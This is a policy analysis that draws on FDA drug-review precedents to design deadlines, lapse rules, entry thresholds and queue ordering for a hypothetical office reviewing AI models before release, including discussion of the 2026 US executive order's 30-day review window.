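If the review deadline is counted from the start of testing, time in the office's queue doesn't count toward it, so the deadline doesn't help a developer who is still waiting. Counting from submission includes that wait but gives developers a reason to send in an incomplete submission early.

The FDA deals with premature submissions by checking that an application is complete before the ten-month review period starts. This check takes place during a 60-day filing period, so a standard application takes up to a year from receipt. The agency encourages companies to meet its reviewers at least two months before applying, to agree on what a complete application will contain. A company may send a few minor items up to 30 days late, but not the full report of a phase 3 trial. If the application is incomplete, the FDA can refuse to file it, and the ten months never begin.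 The company can still insist on a review, but the agency then generally won't read later amendments or ask for missing information, and it will look at a resubmission only when it has staff to spare.

Without the power to refuse incomplete files, reviewers would lose time on each one. Suppose a developer submits a model to the hypothetical office ten days before evaluators can log in to it. Under a 30-day deadline, the team would have only 20 days for a four-week review and would have to drop eight days of testing. A complete file for an AI model would probably include the final version, a second version with its safeguards reduced, working access and the developer's own test results. Checking for these should take a day or two, far less than 60 days.

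A reviewer can also delay a decision by refusing a file as incomplete. Frances Kelsey used this power well against thalidomide, but an official who was merely behind with her work could have sent the same refusal letters. A published checklist and a short time limit for declaring a file incomplete would make that kind of delay harder.

### What stops the clock

Applicants often submit new material during a review. Under the FDA's drug-approval goals, a major amendment, such as a new safety study, can extend the goal date by three months. The agency allows only one such extension in each round of review, and normally grants it only if the new material could lead to approval in that round. If reviewers discover a factory that the company left off its list, the agency can also extend the date by three months.

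An AI developer might repair a model's safeguards in the third week, and the evaluators would then have to repeat some of their tests. A single extension of a week or two would cover a repair like this without letting repeated small updates keep the review open for months. The clock should stop while the developer fails to provide access, since the developer could otherwise gain by being slow. It should keep running if the office has run out of evaluators, because otherwise the deadline would put no pressure on anyone to hire more.

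Requiring the applicant's consent to pause a review deadline is weak protection against delay, because a company that expects a rejection otherwise will usually ask for more time. During the EPA's backlog in 2016, every company with a pending case asked for a suspension.

### What happens when time runs out

A lapse rule sets the legal outcome when a review deadline passes without a decision. One option is automatic clearance, which the United States used for new drugs from 1938 to 1962. Under this rule, a developer that expects a bad result gains from stalling, which it can do by answering questions slowly or handing over thousands of pages in the final week. Politicians who dislike the review can also defeat it by leaving evaluators' posts empty. A reviewer who expects these tactics may object to every model shortly before the deadline, and if objecting has no drawback for the reviewer,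 automatic clearance becomes a hold in practice.

If the model instead stays on hold, the developer loses money every week and will probably answer questions the same day. The reviewer, however, can now gain from stalling. An official who fears blame for wrongly clearing a model can block it indefinitely by doing nothing, without writing down a reason that someone could challenge. A rival already selling a similar model also gains from the delay, so it has a motive to keep sending the office new concerns.

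The developer could go to court over a delayed review. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, which is about agency rulemaking, explains that people affected by a delay can sue to compel an action the law requires, but not one Congress left to the agency's discretion. Even a successful suit might well take longer than the model's commercial life.

The law can also refer an unfinished review to a named official, who must release or hold the model within, say, a week and publish the reasons. Neither the developer nor the reviewer can then get a particular result just by waiting. Both can still gain from stalling, because a developer that has withheld evidence can argue that nobody found anything wrong, and a review office can pass its awkward cases to the official. The official is also an obvious person to lobby. The law must still specify whether the model is automatically cleared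 or stays on hold if the official does nothing.

How well each rule works depends on how many reviews miss the deadline. Suppose the hypothetical office had one team, received ten models a year, and had a 30-day deadline starting at submission, but finished every review even if it was late. About eight models a year would reach day 30 without a verdict, and the team wouldn't have started testing six of those. Automatic clearance would release all eight. A continued hold would keep developers waiting as long as they would with no deadline. Referral would require the official to write eight decisions a year, six of them without any test results.

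With two teams, about four models a year would reach the deadline before their reviews were finished, and the teams would have begun testing nearly all of them. An official could reasonably weigh the partial results against the drawbacks of more delay within a week.

The best rule for what happens when a review misses its deadline also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. Automatic clearance does limited damage with a hosted model, as long as the evaluators finish their work, because the developer can still withdraw the model if they find a problem. Published weights can't be recalled, so it is better to refer the case and keep the release on hold.

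### How a drug trial starts after 30 days

American drug law has long used automatic clearance at one stage, the start of human trials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a clinical hold, which can delay a planned trial or suspend one already running.

The FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for the agency's staff, describes what happens during those 30 days. If reviewers find a possible reason for a hold, they first try to resolve the problem with the company, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The director of the review division then decides, and cannot delegate the decision to anyone more junior. The director can impose the hold by telephone but then has 30 days to send the company a written explanation of the reasons and the steps it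 must take. A hold may also be partial, stopping one trial or part of a trial while the rest go ahead.

The lapse rule, which lets a trial begin if the FDA hasn't objected in time, no longer applies once the director has imposed a hold. The company must send a response that addresses every problem, and the FDA has 30 days to answer it. If the response is incomplete, the agency tells the company within 14 days and the 30-day period doesn't begin. If the agency misses the 30-day deadline, the trial stays on hold, and under the manual, staff should notify the company and record the reason.

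This arrangement makes a short deadline workable. Reviewers have a narrow question to answer, since the manual tells them not to raise problems that belong in an application to sell the drug. Those who see no need for a hold can finish writing up their review by day 60, a month after the trial may have started. Holds are also quick to impose. When the FDA wrote its rules, one commenter wanted most holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that the procedures suited a process that "gives reviewers little time to decide".

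The precedent fits some AI releases better than others. A first trial usually involves fewer than 100 people, all of whom have agreed to take part, and doctors monitor them. Giving a small group of known users access to a hosted model is fairly similar. A public launch is more like putting the drug on sale, which requires the FDA's explicit approval.

### Goal dates for drug approval

The ten-month and six-month dates for drug approval work differently from the 30-day rule, because if the FDA misses one, the drug stays off the market. The pressure on the agency to meet these dates comes mainly from the law that introduced them in 1992. That law also lets the agency collect fees from drug companies, and Congress has to renew it every five years.

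This has been enough to make the agency punctual. The FDA met all 12 of its review goals for applications and supplements received in fiscal year 2022. HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes* reports that the main goals would stay the same under an agreement proposed for 2028 to 2032. An AI office could therefore meet nearly all its deadlines without automatic clearance, provided it has enough staff and loses something when it is late.

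The FDA can meet a goal date by rejecting the drug. To "review and act on" an application means to send the company a decision letter, which lists the problems if the answer is no. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a rejection just before the deadline often returns the work to the company, at much less risk to the agency's reputation than an approval. Anyone judging an AI office by whether it meets its deadlines should therefore also count how many models it sent back in the last few days before them.

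Once a drug review misses its goal date, it can no longer help the agency meet its 90% on-time target, so staff have less reason to hurry with it than with a review that is still on time. An office that published how late its overdue reviews were, as well as how many there were, would keep some pressure on staff to finish them.

### Whether deadlines make decisions worse

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and his co-authors Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether the goal dates had led the agency to approve drugs too hastily. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* compared new drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. They measured the difference with odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance it happens divided by the chance it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 2 means one group's odds are twice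 the other's.

For drugs approved just before the deadline, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high. The odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high, and the odds that the manufacturer would stop selling at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high. These estimates were imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8.

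FDA economists found errors in Carpenter's data, and he accepted some of their corrections. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many as well, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the original figures, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. After the corrections, the rates were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

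Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 at other times. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 12% and 6%. With so few cases, whether the result is convincing can depend on a handful of disputed approval dates or warnings.

In the 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues analyzed timing and safety separately. For timing, they used 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. After the six-month deadline for priority drugs took effect, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and 12 times as likely as in the eighth. Before there were deadlines, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in either of the other two. Standard drugs had a 12-month deadline at first, and approvals peaked in the twelfth month. After the deadline became ten months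 in 1997, the peak moved to the tenth month, although the drop after that month was not statistically significant.

The safety analysis covered 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had an odds ratio of 3.27 for a later black-box warning and 6.92 for a safety withdrawal. The published standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 and 1.5 to 32. These drugs also drew more safety alerts. The 2008 analysis had found that manufacturers were more likely to stop selling some form of these drugs. That result became weaker, with an odds ratio of 1.54 that chance could easily explain.

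Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the safety result again in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was one of the FDA economists who had challenged the 2008 study. The paper argued that the follow-up still contained clear errors and left out obvious factors that might explain the link. With the data cleaned and those factors added, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant.

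The evidence that deadlines affect timing is convincing, because the peak moved when the deadline did, but their effect on safety is unproven. Drugs that raise difficult questions may both take until the deadline to review and turn out to be riskier, even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs on observable characteristics, but matching cannot remove differences nobody recorded. The economists' result doesn't establish that deadlines are harmless either, because a sample with so few withdrawals could easily fail to show a real effect.

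Their suggested mechanism is still worth taking seriously. The FDA settles a drug's label late in the review, and often consults outside advisers late as well. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, staff complained of rushing labels to meet deadlines. A later black-box warning may mean that the original label was rushed, even if the FDA was right to approve the drug. The researchers also found that the FDA consulted advisory committees less often once it had deadlines. It is less clear whether it consulted them least often just before a deadline, since only one of their two models showed a significant difference.

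The equivalent stage in an AI review is deciding what the test results mean and what the developer should fix. An office could protect time for this by ending new tests a week before the deadline. This would have little downside and would be a sensible precaution even if the link between deadlines and safety turned out to be weak.

Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that outside pressure also grows near a deadline, as investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in. He favored more money for staff and less reliance on deadlines.

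### How the American window shrank from 90 days to 30

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI review on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to trusted partners, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but BGR and IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* both describe it as voluntary, so the signed order probably changed the review's length more than its legal force.

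If every review took exactly four weeks and began on the day the developer provided access, 30 days would leave two days to spare. Setting aside a week to interpret the results would leave about three weeks for testing, which Charnock and colleagues think often limits evaluators to basic methods and obvious weaknesses.

A deadline is much harder to meet for an office with a queue. Reviews at the invented office average four weeks but vary in length. The next table shows the share of reviews it would finish within each of the three periods, counted from submission.

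| Situation at the invented office | Finished in 14 days | Finished in 30 days | Finished in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team is always free | 39% | 66% | 96% |
| Two teams, 10 models a year | 33% | 59% | 94% |
| One team, 10 models a year | 11% | 22% | 52% |

Two teams with a 30-day window would finish slightly more reviews on time than one team with a 90-day window. Hiring a second team would therefore help the office more than restoring the longer window, and it would shorten the average delay rather than allow it to grow. With a 14-day window, even an office with no queue would miss most of its deadlines.

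The order's 30 days are not really a deadline in Carpenter's sense, because nobody faces a penalty when they end. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text, sets only a maximum, so a developer that gives access for five days still complies. The order also sets no time limit for deciding whether a model is covered, and has no rule for pausing the 30 days if access fails or the developer changes the model.

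The order also has no lapse rule. It creates no power to hold a model, so the developer may legally go ahead on day 31, even if the evaluators have found something alarming. In this respect the order is weaker than the 30-day rule for drug trials, which lets the FDA stop a trial with a telephone call. The agencies may have filled some of these gaps in their framework, but they had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

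### Signs that a deadline is failing

Decisions that bunch just before the deadline are the best-known warning that the deadline is distorting reviews, but bunching can also occur when nothing is wrong. If a standard review takes four weeks and the deadline is 30 days, most verdicts will arrive in the last few days even if nobody is rushing. Bunching is more worrying when the reviews should have taken very different amounts of time. If a minor update and a model with new hacking abilities both receive a verdict on day 29, the deadline probably determined how thorough at least one of the reviews was. An office that reviews ten models a year will also need several years of decisions before it can learn much from a statistical test.

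Repeated clock stops are easier to detect. An office that reports an average review time of 28 days may be leaving out weeks when the clock was stopped, so it should also publish the calendar days from submission to decision and record who asked for each stop and why. If the calendar time grows while the official time stays at 28 days, the office is probably using stops to hide a shortage of evaluators.

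Dropped tests are the most dangerous sign because counting the days a review takes doesn't reveal them. The office can expose them by listing its planned tests before the review period starts and publishing, with the verdict, which ones it ran and which it cut short. Some omissions will have good reasons, such as an early result that made a later test pointless. If the office repeatedly drops the same slow test, the deadline is too short or the office has too few staff.

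## Deciding which models are reviewed first

A deadline limits how long one model waits, but it doesn't reduce the evaluators' work. An office can reduce that work by admitting fewer models. With one team, the hypothetical office takes an average of 17.3 weeks per model when it admits ten a year and 7.4 weeks when it admits six. The other four reach the public without review, so the entry rule has to exclude the four that least need it. The office must also decide which of the remaining models to test first.

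### Who has to join the queue

The easiest entry rule to apply is a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A developer knows this figure roughly before training begins, so the developer and the office can plan around it. But compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do. By the usual estimate, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a third of the EU's threshold for the most capable models. It matched leading American models on many benchmarks when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its weights in December 2024.

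A developer can also deliberately stay under a compute limit by training a large model, keeping it in-house and using its answers to train a small one, a technique called distillation. The rule can count the large model's compute towards the small one's total, but it can't easily account for compute used after release, when the same model can solve harder problems if someone pays for it to work on them longer.

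A limit on measured ability is closer to what the office cares about, but someone has to test each model first to find out whether it needs further testing. If the developer runs that first test, it can keep the score down by giving the model few tools and little time. Even an honest developer may get a low score from a limited test, as AISI has warned about tests of hacking ability. An ability limit also misses any danger that nobody thought to measure.

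Some laws base a developer's duties on its size. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares start-ups a burden that could put them out of business, and revenue is easy to check. But a young company can train a leading model before it has sold much. A large company could also let a small partner release its model in order to avoid the threshold.

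An office can combine these rules by giving a quick screening to every model above a compute limit and a full review to the most capable of them. If 20 models a year passed the compute limit at the invented office, reviewing all of them would take one team 80 weeks. A two-day screening of each would take eight weeks, and full reviews of the six most capable would take another 24, which one team could manage in a year. Two days is very little time to find out what a model can do, so the office would have to set the threshold for a full review well below the level of capability that worries it.

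### Short reviews for updates

Once the office has cleared a model, it needs a rule for when to review later versions. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. Using that threshold to trigger safety reviews would miss some of the most dangerous changes, because a developer can train the safeguards out of a model with a tiny fraction of the original compute, or connect it to new tools without any training.

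A short review can catch many such changes. The evaluators rerun a fixed set of tests that they ran on the earlier version, and start a full review if the results differ by more than a set margin. They should compare each update with the last version that had a full review. If they compared it with the previous update, a developer could avoid a full review by splitting a big upgrade into small ones. With a margin of five points, ten updates that each raised a hacking score by four points would all pass, though the score would have risen by 40. The evaluators also need to include some new tasks each time, or the developer could train the model to behave well on the old ones.

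Short reviews still use up capacity. If each of the ten models at the hypothetical office had two updates a year, and each update took two working days to check, the checks would add eight weeks of work a year to the existing 40. If one team handled all reviews in order of arrival, the average wait before a review would rise from 13 weeks to about 40. Developers would wait that long even for a two-day check of a minor update.

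### What a secret threshold costs developers

A developer can plan for a review only if it knows whether its model will need one. The US threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, and the framework around it is unpublished. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk. A person familiar with the government's briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

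A developer who is unsure whether a model needs review may submit it unnecessarily. That could delay the launch by up to 30 days, and the developer's own staff might have only limited access to the model during the review, since the framework reportedly requires high-security storage. Unnecessary submissions also delay the review of other models. If four of the ten models at the hypothetical office were submitted only because their developers couldn't tell whether review was required, a clear rule would cut the average time for the other six by more than half.

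The executive order lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, which would help if the answer came early. But according to Nolan, companies were told to submit models as close to launch as possible, so a developer may learn the answer only after it has planned the launch.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, appear to be outside the framework. This gap is odd because the case for review before release is strongest for published weights. It may also worry their developers, some of whom told Nolan that customers could come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies working with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

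*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The government has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could describe the level of ability at which a model is covered. For example, it could say that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Developers could then run their own tests and make a reasonable guess about whether their models are covered.

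### The order that costs least

First come, first served is simple and seems fair, but it can be expensive. Suppose developers submit three models to the invented office on the same day. Model A costs the public $10 million for each week it waits and takes four weeks to review. B costs $6 million a week and takes one week. C costs $3 million a week and takes two. The office has one team, and each model's wait includes the time spent on its own review.

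| Model | Weekly cost ($ million) | Weeks of review | Weekly cost divided by weeks of review | Total cost in the order A, B, C | Total cost in the order B, A, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 21 | 21 |
| All three | | | | 91 | 77 |

If the team reviews the models in the order A, B, C, it finishes A after four weeks, B after five and C after seven, at a total cost of $91 million. Reviewing B first delays A by one week, which costs $10 million, but finishes B four weeks sooner, which saves $24 million. The total cost falls by $14 million to $77 million.

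To find the cheapest order, the office divides each model's weekly cost of waiting by its weeks of review and starts with the highest result. Operations researchers call this Smith's rule. It works because in any other order, the office could save money by swapping two adjacent models, as with A and B. Ranking by only one of the two numbers can cost more. Ranking by weekly cost gives A, B, C again, and taking the shortest reviews first gives B, C, A, which costs $85 million.

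The rule usually puts updates near the front. An update that would bring $5 million a week and takes two working days (0.4 weeks) to check scores 12.5, while a new model that would bring $45 million a week and takes four weeks scores 11.25.

Nobody can estimate the benefit of a new model accurately, but ranking models requires less accuracy than deciding to hold one. If the office overestimates every model's benefit tenfold, the order stays the same. Errors can change the order when they affect some models more than others, and developers have a reason to exaggerate the benefits of their own models. The office should therefore make its own estimates, perhaps by sorting models into three or four broad classes. It should also rank the queue again whenever a team becomes free. If models A and B do much the same job, the benefit lost each week B waits falls sharply once A is on sale.

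### How the default changes the order

The table shows the benefits lost while the office holds a model, so its figures apply under default-deny. Under default-allow, the public already has the model during the wait for review, so the loss from delay is the weekly harm that a review would stop. That harm depends on how dangerous the model is and on the chance that the evaluators would find the problem.

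Suppose that if the office let developers release all three models at once, reviewing A would prevent $2 million of expected harm a week, reviewing B would prevent $1 million and reviewing C would prevent $8 million.

| Model | Weeks of review | Score under default-deny | Score under default-allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |

The best order is B, A, C under default-deny and C, B, A under default-allow. If the office switched from default-deny to default-allow but kept the same order, the harm before review would be $67 million instead of $33 million.

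Signs of danger also move a model forward in the queue under default-allow, but back under default-deny, because there the public loses less by waiting for a model that the office will probably reject. The most suspicious models could then wait a very long time for a verdict. The public is safe from them in the meantime, apart from the risks of theft and the developer's internal use, but a developer whose model only looks suspicious has no chance to show that it is safe.

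An office that held open-weight models until they were reviewed, but let hosted models launch before review, would have both kinds in one queue. In the earlier worked example, reviewing a hosted model would prevent about $200 million of harm over two years, or roughly $1.9 million a week, while holding a model would cost $50 million a week. If both reviews took the same time, the office would review the held model first unless the hosted one were about 26 times as dangerous as in the example. Ranking strictly by the weekly cost of delay could therefore leave hosted models in use for months without review. Releasing hosted models before review is much easier to defend if the office reserves some reviews for them.

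### Fast lanes for urgent cases

The FDA sorts drug applications into a standard group and a priority group instead of ranking them individually. The goal date for priority applications is four months earlier, but the evidence required is the same. A drug qualifies for priority review if it treats a serious condition and would be significantly safer or more effective than existing drugs. The FDA checks every application against these criteria and tells the company the result within 60 days, according to GAO's *Priority Review Vouchers*.

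The actual difference has been less than four months. In 2018 the median review took 7.6 months for priority drugs and a little over ten months for standard ones, according to research cited in *RFK Jr.'s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* (2026), an article by FactCheck.org.

Congress added the breakthrough designation in 2012, for drugs whose early trials suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. The FDA gives companies with the designation intensive advice while they are still running trials. The designation seems to shorten the final review only slightly. Xconomy's *Drug Review Times Not Shortened Much by Single Expedited Review Designation* reported GAO's findings on breakthrough designation and two other programmes for speeding up drugs. Applications that used two or three of them took an average of 17 days less to review than applications that used none. The designation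 may save more time earlier, by helping companies design better trials.

Critics also complain that the FDA's fast programmes have grown to cover most new drugs. Priority review saves each applicant less time as more applicants receive it. The next table shows this for the hypothetical office, with one team and ten models a year. Urgent models go ahead of ordinary ones but can't interrupt a review already under way.

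| Urgent models a year, out of ten | Average wait for an urgent model | Average wait for an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 weeks | 15.8 weeks |
| 5 | 5 weeks | 21.7 weeks |
| 9 | 10 weeks | 43.3 weeks |

The average wait across all ten models is 13.3 weeks in every row, the same as with no fast lane. If all reviews take equally long, priority only moves the delay from some developers to others. With two urgent models a year, the other eight wait about two and a half weeks longer, which may be a good trade. With nine urgent models, each waits only about three weeks less, while the remaining model waits ten months.

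At the hypothetical office, reserving a team for emergencies would make ordinary models wait longer without getting urgent ones reviewed sooner. If the office had two teams and reserved one for the two urgent models, the eight ordinary models would wait an average of 6.4 weeks for the other team. The urgent models would still wait about 0.7 weeks, because both would occasionally arrive close together. If both teams took models from a single queue, all ten would wait an average of 0.7 weeks.

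An office with only one team can interrupt ordinary reviews when an urgent model arrives. With two urgent models a year, this would cut their average wait from 3.6 weeks to 0.7 and add only about 0.7 weeks to the time each ordinary model spends at the office. These figures assume that the team can resume an interrupted review without losing work. That is probably optimistic, since evaluators may have to rebuild a test environment or arrange access again, but the gain is large enough that interrupting reviews would still be worthwhile if some work were lost.

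### Whether to sell a place in the queue

In 2007 Congress created a kind of priority that companies can trade. The Duke University economists Ridley, Grabowski and Moe had proposed it as a way to pay for drugs against tropical diseases, whose patients are mostly too poor to make such drugs profitable, according to Stefanakis, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Neglected Tropical Disease Drug and Vaccine Development Pipelines*.

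A company that gets such a drug approved receives a priority review voucher. It can use the voucher to get a six-month review for any other drug, or sell the voucher to another company. Congress extended the programme to rare childhood diseases in 2012 and to defences against biological, chemical and nuclear threats in 2016.

GAO found that voucher prices ranged from $67.5 million in 2014 to $350 million in 2015, and from $80 million to $130 million between February 2017 and September 2019. Prices have since risen again. *CRADA Leads to Sale of Rare Pediatric Disease PRV* (Salgaller, 2026) reports that one voucher sold for $205 million in February 2026, and that autumn Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell another for $190 million. *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (Ridley, 2017) notes that a voucher typically saves about four months, so the buyer in the Egetis sale valued each week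 saved at about $11 million or more.

There is little evidence that these sums have drawn companies into new research. GAO found one study of each type of voucher. Neither the tropical disease voucher nor the childhood disease voucher was associated with more drugs entering trials, though drugs eligible for the childhood disease voucher were more likely to advance from phase 1 to phase 2. The third study found that 25 of 26 drugs and vaccines against biological and other threats already had public support. All seven drug companies that GAO asked said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but they had an interest in keeping the programme.

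*Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) examined all 14 tropical disease vouchers awarded up to 2024. The FDA typically approved the drug that earned the voucher about nine years after a country with the disease had started using it. Knight Therapeutics, for example, sent the FDA existing studies of miltefosine, which India had approved in 2002. The company won approval in 2014 and sold its voucher for $125 million. The programme rewarded some important new drugs, including bedaquiline for tuberculosis, but Congress could have avoided rewarding old ones by limiting vouchers to drugs that no country was already using.

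Vouchers also create work for the FDA. A company that uses one pays an extra fee, about $2.5 million in 2019, and gives 90 days' notice. FDA officials told GAO that 90 days might not be enough to find reviewers with the right expertise, and that the agency couldn't tell whether the fees covered its costs. The strain was limited, since drugs with vouchers made up less than 1% of the agency's reviews each year from 2011 to 2018, but a small AI office would have more trouble handling even one voucher.

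The simplest version for an AI office would be to sell places directly. In the example with three models, B's developer would gain $24 million by going ahead of A, while A's developer would lose $10 million. Both would be better off if B's developer paid A's $15 million to swap. If every developer's loss from waiting equalled the public's loss, such trades would lead to the order with the lowest total cost, without officials having to estimate anything.

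But the two losses can differ widely, especially when a rival already sells a nearly equal model. A developer might also buy an early place mainly to keep a rival's model off the market. A fee that covered only the evaluators' work would be far too low. For example, if a model with a four-week review jumped ahead of three models whose delay costs the public $45 million a week each, the extra delay would cost $540 million. An office would do better to rank models by public benefit and forbid the sale of places. A government that wants more safety research can fund it directly.

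### How to keep small developers from waiting longest

Selling priority would favour large companies. Goh and colleagues found that almost all the known buyers of tropical disease vouchers were large. Small drug companies can still gain by selling the vouchers they earn, and one small non-profit told GAO that it relied entirely on such a sale to make its drug available. A small AI developer could gain in the same way only if the office gave it a place in the queue that other companies wanted to buy.

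Ranking by public benefit can be almost as hard on small developers. A model from a start-up with few customers will usually have a low weekly benefit, so models that large developers submit later may be reviewed first. If the other nine models at the invented office always outranked the start-up's, it would wait an average of 43 weeks, as the table of urgent cases shows. A large company can rely on income from its other products for that long, but a start-up may run out of money. The public would then lose a competitor as well as a product, and the weekly benefit doesn't include that loss.

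The office could give every fourth review to whichever model had waited longest. Once the start-up's model was the oldest in the queue, at most four reviews would have to finish before its own began, which would take about 16 weeks on average. A more valuable model would sometimes wait an extra four weeks as a result. The office could also limit each developer to one model in the queue at a time, so that a large company with five new models couldn't fill it. The company would have to choose the model that mattered most to it, which would give the office honest information about its priorities.

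A small developer's model may also take longer to review, because the developer has fewer staff to arrange access and answer questions. Under the ordering rule, a longer review lowers the model's score further. Standard software for giving evaluators access and a published list of the files a submission needs would both help. Exempting small developers from review would spare them the wait, but it would also let them release dangerous models unreviewed, so an exemption suits only models that pass a screening.

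### Political selection and published criteria

In June 2025 the FDA announced another kind of voucher, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which a company can't sell. The agency promised holders a decision in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of the five national priorities listed in the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*: addressing public health crises, providing innovative therapies, meeting large unmet needs, moving manufacturing to the United States, and making drugs more affordable.

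The programme produced some quick approvals, but officials did not count the filing period of up to 60 days. Some of the work took place even before that period, because officials asked companies for material ahead of the formal submission.

| Drug | What the FDA approved | Days from filing | Days from submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zongertinib | Wider use of a lung cancer drug approved in 2025 | 44 | 104 |
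| Tec-Dara | A combination of two existing blood cancer drugs | 55 | 90 |
| Orforglipron | A new weight-loss pill of an established type | 50 | 71 |

All three are well under the usual ten months, but the comparison makes the programme look better than it should, because reviewers already knew a lot about these drugs or similar ones. Aaron Kesselheim, who studies drug regulation at Harvard, called it "comparing apples and gorillas". The FDA had also been this fast before. It approved an HIV drug in 42 days in 1996, and in 2001 it approved Gleevec, a leukaemia drug that changed the outlook for patients, 72 days after submission. The agency evidently doesn't need a voucher to move quickly when a drug is clearly important and the evidence is good.

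In January 2026 the FDA delayed two reviews in its new voucher program after its scientists raised concerns about safety and effectiveness, including the death of a patient, according to Reuters' *US FDA delays two drug reviews in new voucher program* (2026). Newsday reported that officials had told some staff working on an obesity pill that they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. The agency was also short of staff, having lost 3,859 employees in 2025 by the count of Public Citizen, a consumer group.

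Most of the criticism was about who got the vouchers. Several companies received one after discussing lower drug prices with the Trump administration, though affordability was one of the official priorities. In April 2026 the FDA gave vouchers to three companies developing psychedelic drugs. The White House was campaigning for such treatments at the time, following conversations between the president and the podcaster Joe Rogan. The timing doesn't prove that anyone traded a voucher for a favour, but outsiders couldn't rule it out, because political appointees took part in the selection and the FDA didn't explain how it chose between eligible drugs.

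The programme's future is unclear. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in November that the FDA had stopped moving forward with it. The health department replied that it was continuing. The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, but had issued no new vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. One of the last approvals, in August, was for daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug. *Revolution drug heralded as a pancreatic cancer breakthrough cleared by FDA* (Wu, 2026) reported that it came a month after the company completed its submission. Yet the programme's council never examined the drug, and the timing was typical of breakthrough cancer drugs under the FDA's existing procedures.

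An AI office would face similar pressure. A fast review could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer, and the White House already takes a close interest in which models reach the public. Publishing a list of priorities wouldn't be much protection. The FDA published its five priorities, but the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, called them poorly defined and the selection opaque. Even the drug industry, which stood to gain from faster reviews, asked for more openness, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

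Criteria limit favouritism when they are precise enough for an outsider to predict the result. The ordering rule can meet that standard if the office publishes how it estimates the weekly cost of waiting and the length of a review. Before adopting the criteria, the office could ask two officials to use them separately to rank the same ten past submissions. If the rankings differed widely, the criteria would be too vague to limit favouritism.

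Career staff should rank the models. Ministers may sometimes have a good reason to move a model up the queue, for example if it could help stop a cyberattack, but they should have to put the order in writing and sign it. Developers will want to keep their launch plans secret, so the office may have to wait until a model is on sale to publish its score and place in the queue. A developer that had waited longer could still see that a lower-scoring rival was reviewed first, and ask who signed the order.

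## Limited release during review and withdrawal afterwards

A long review queue does less harm if some people can use a model before its review is complete. In a staged release, the developer gives a limited group of users access first, while testing continues. This works only for hosted models, since users who received the weights could pass on copies.

In one earlier example, half of a hosted model's risk arose in the first four weeks. Withholding the model from everyone for those weeks cost $200 million, while releasing it to everyone led to $100 million of expected harm that a review could have prevented. The developer could instead have given it to selected users who brought only 10% of that risk.

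| What happens during the four-week review | Benefit lost | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the model | $200 million | none | $200 million |
| Everybody gets it | none | $100 million | $100 million |
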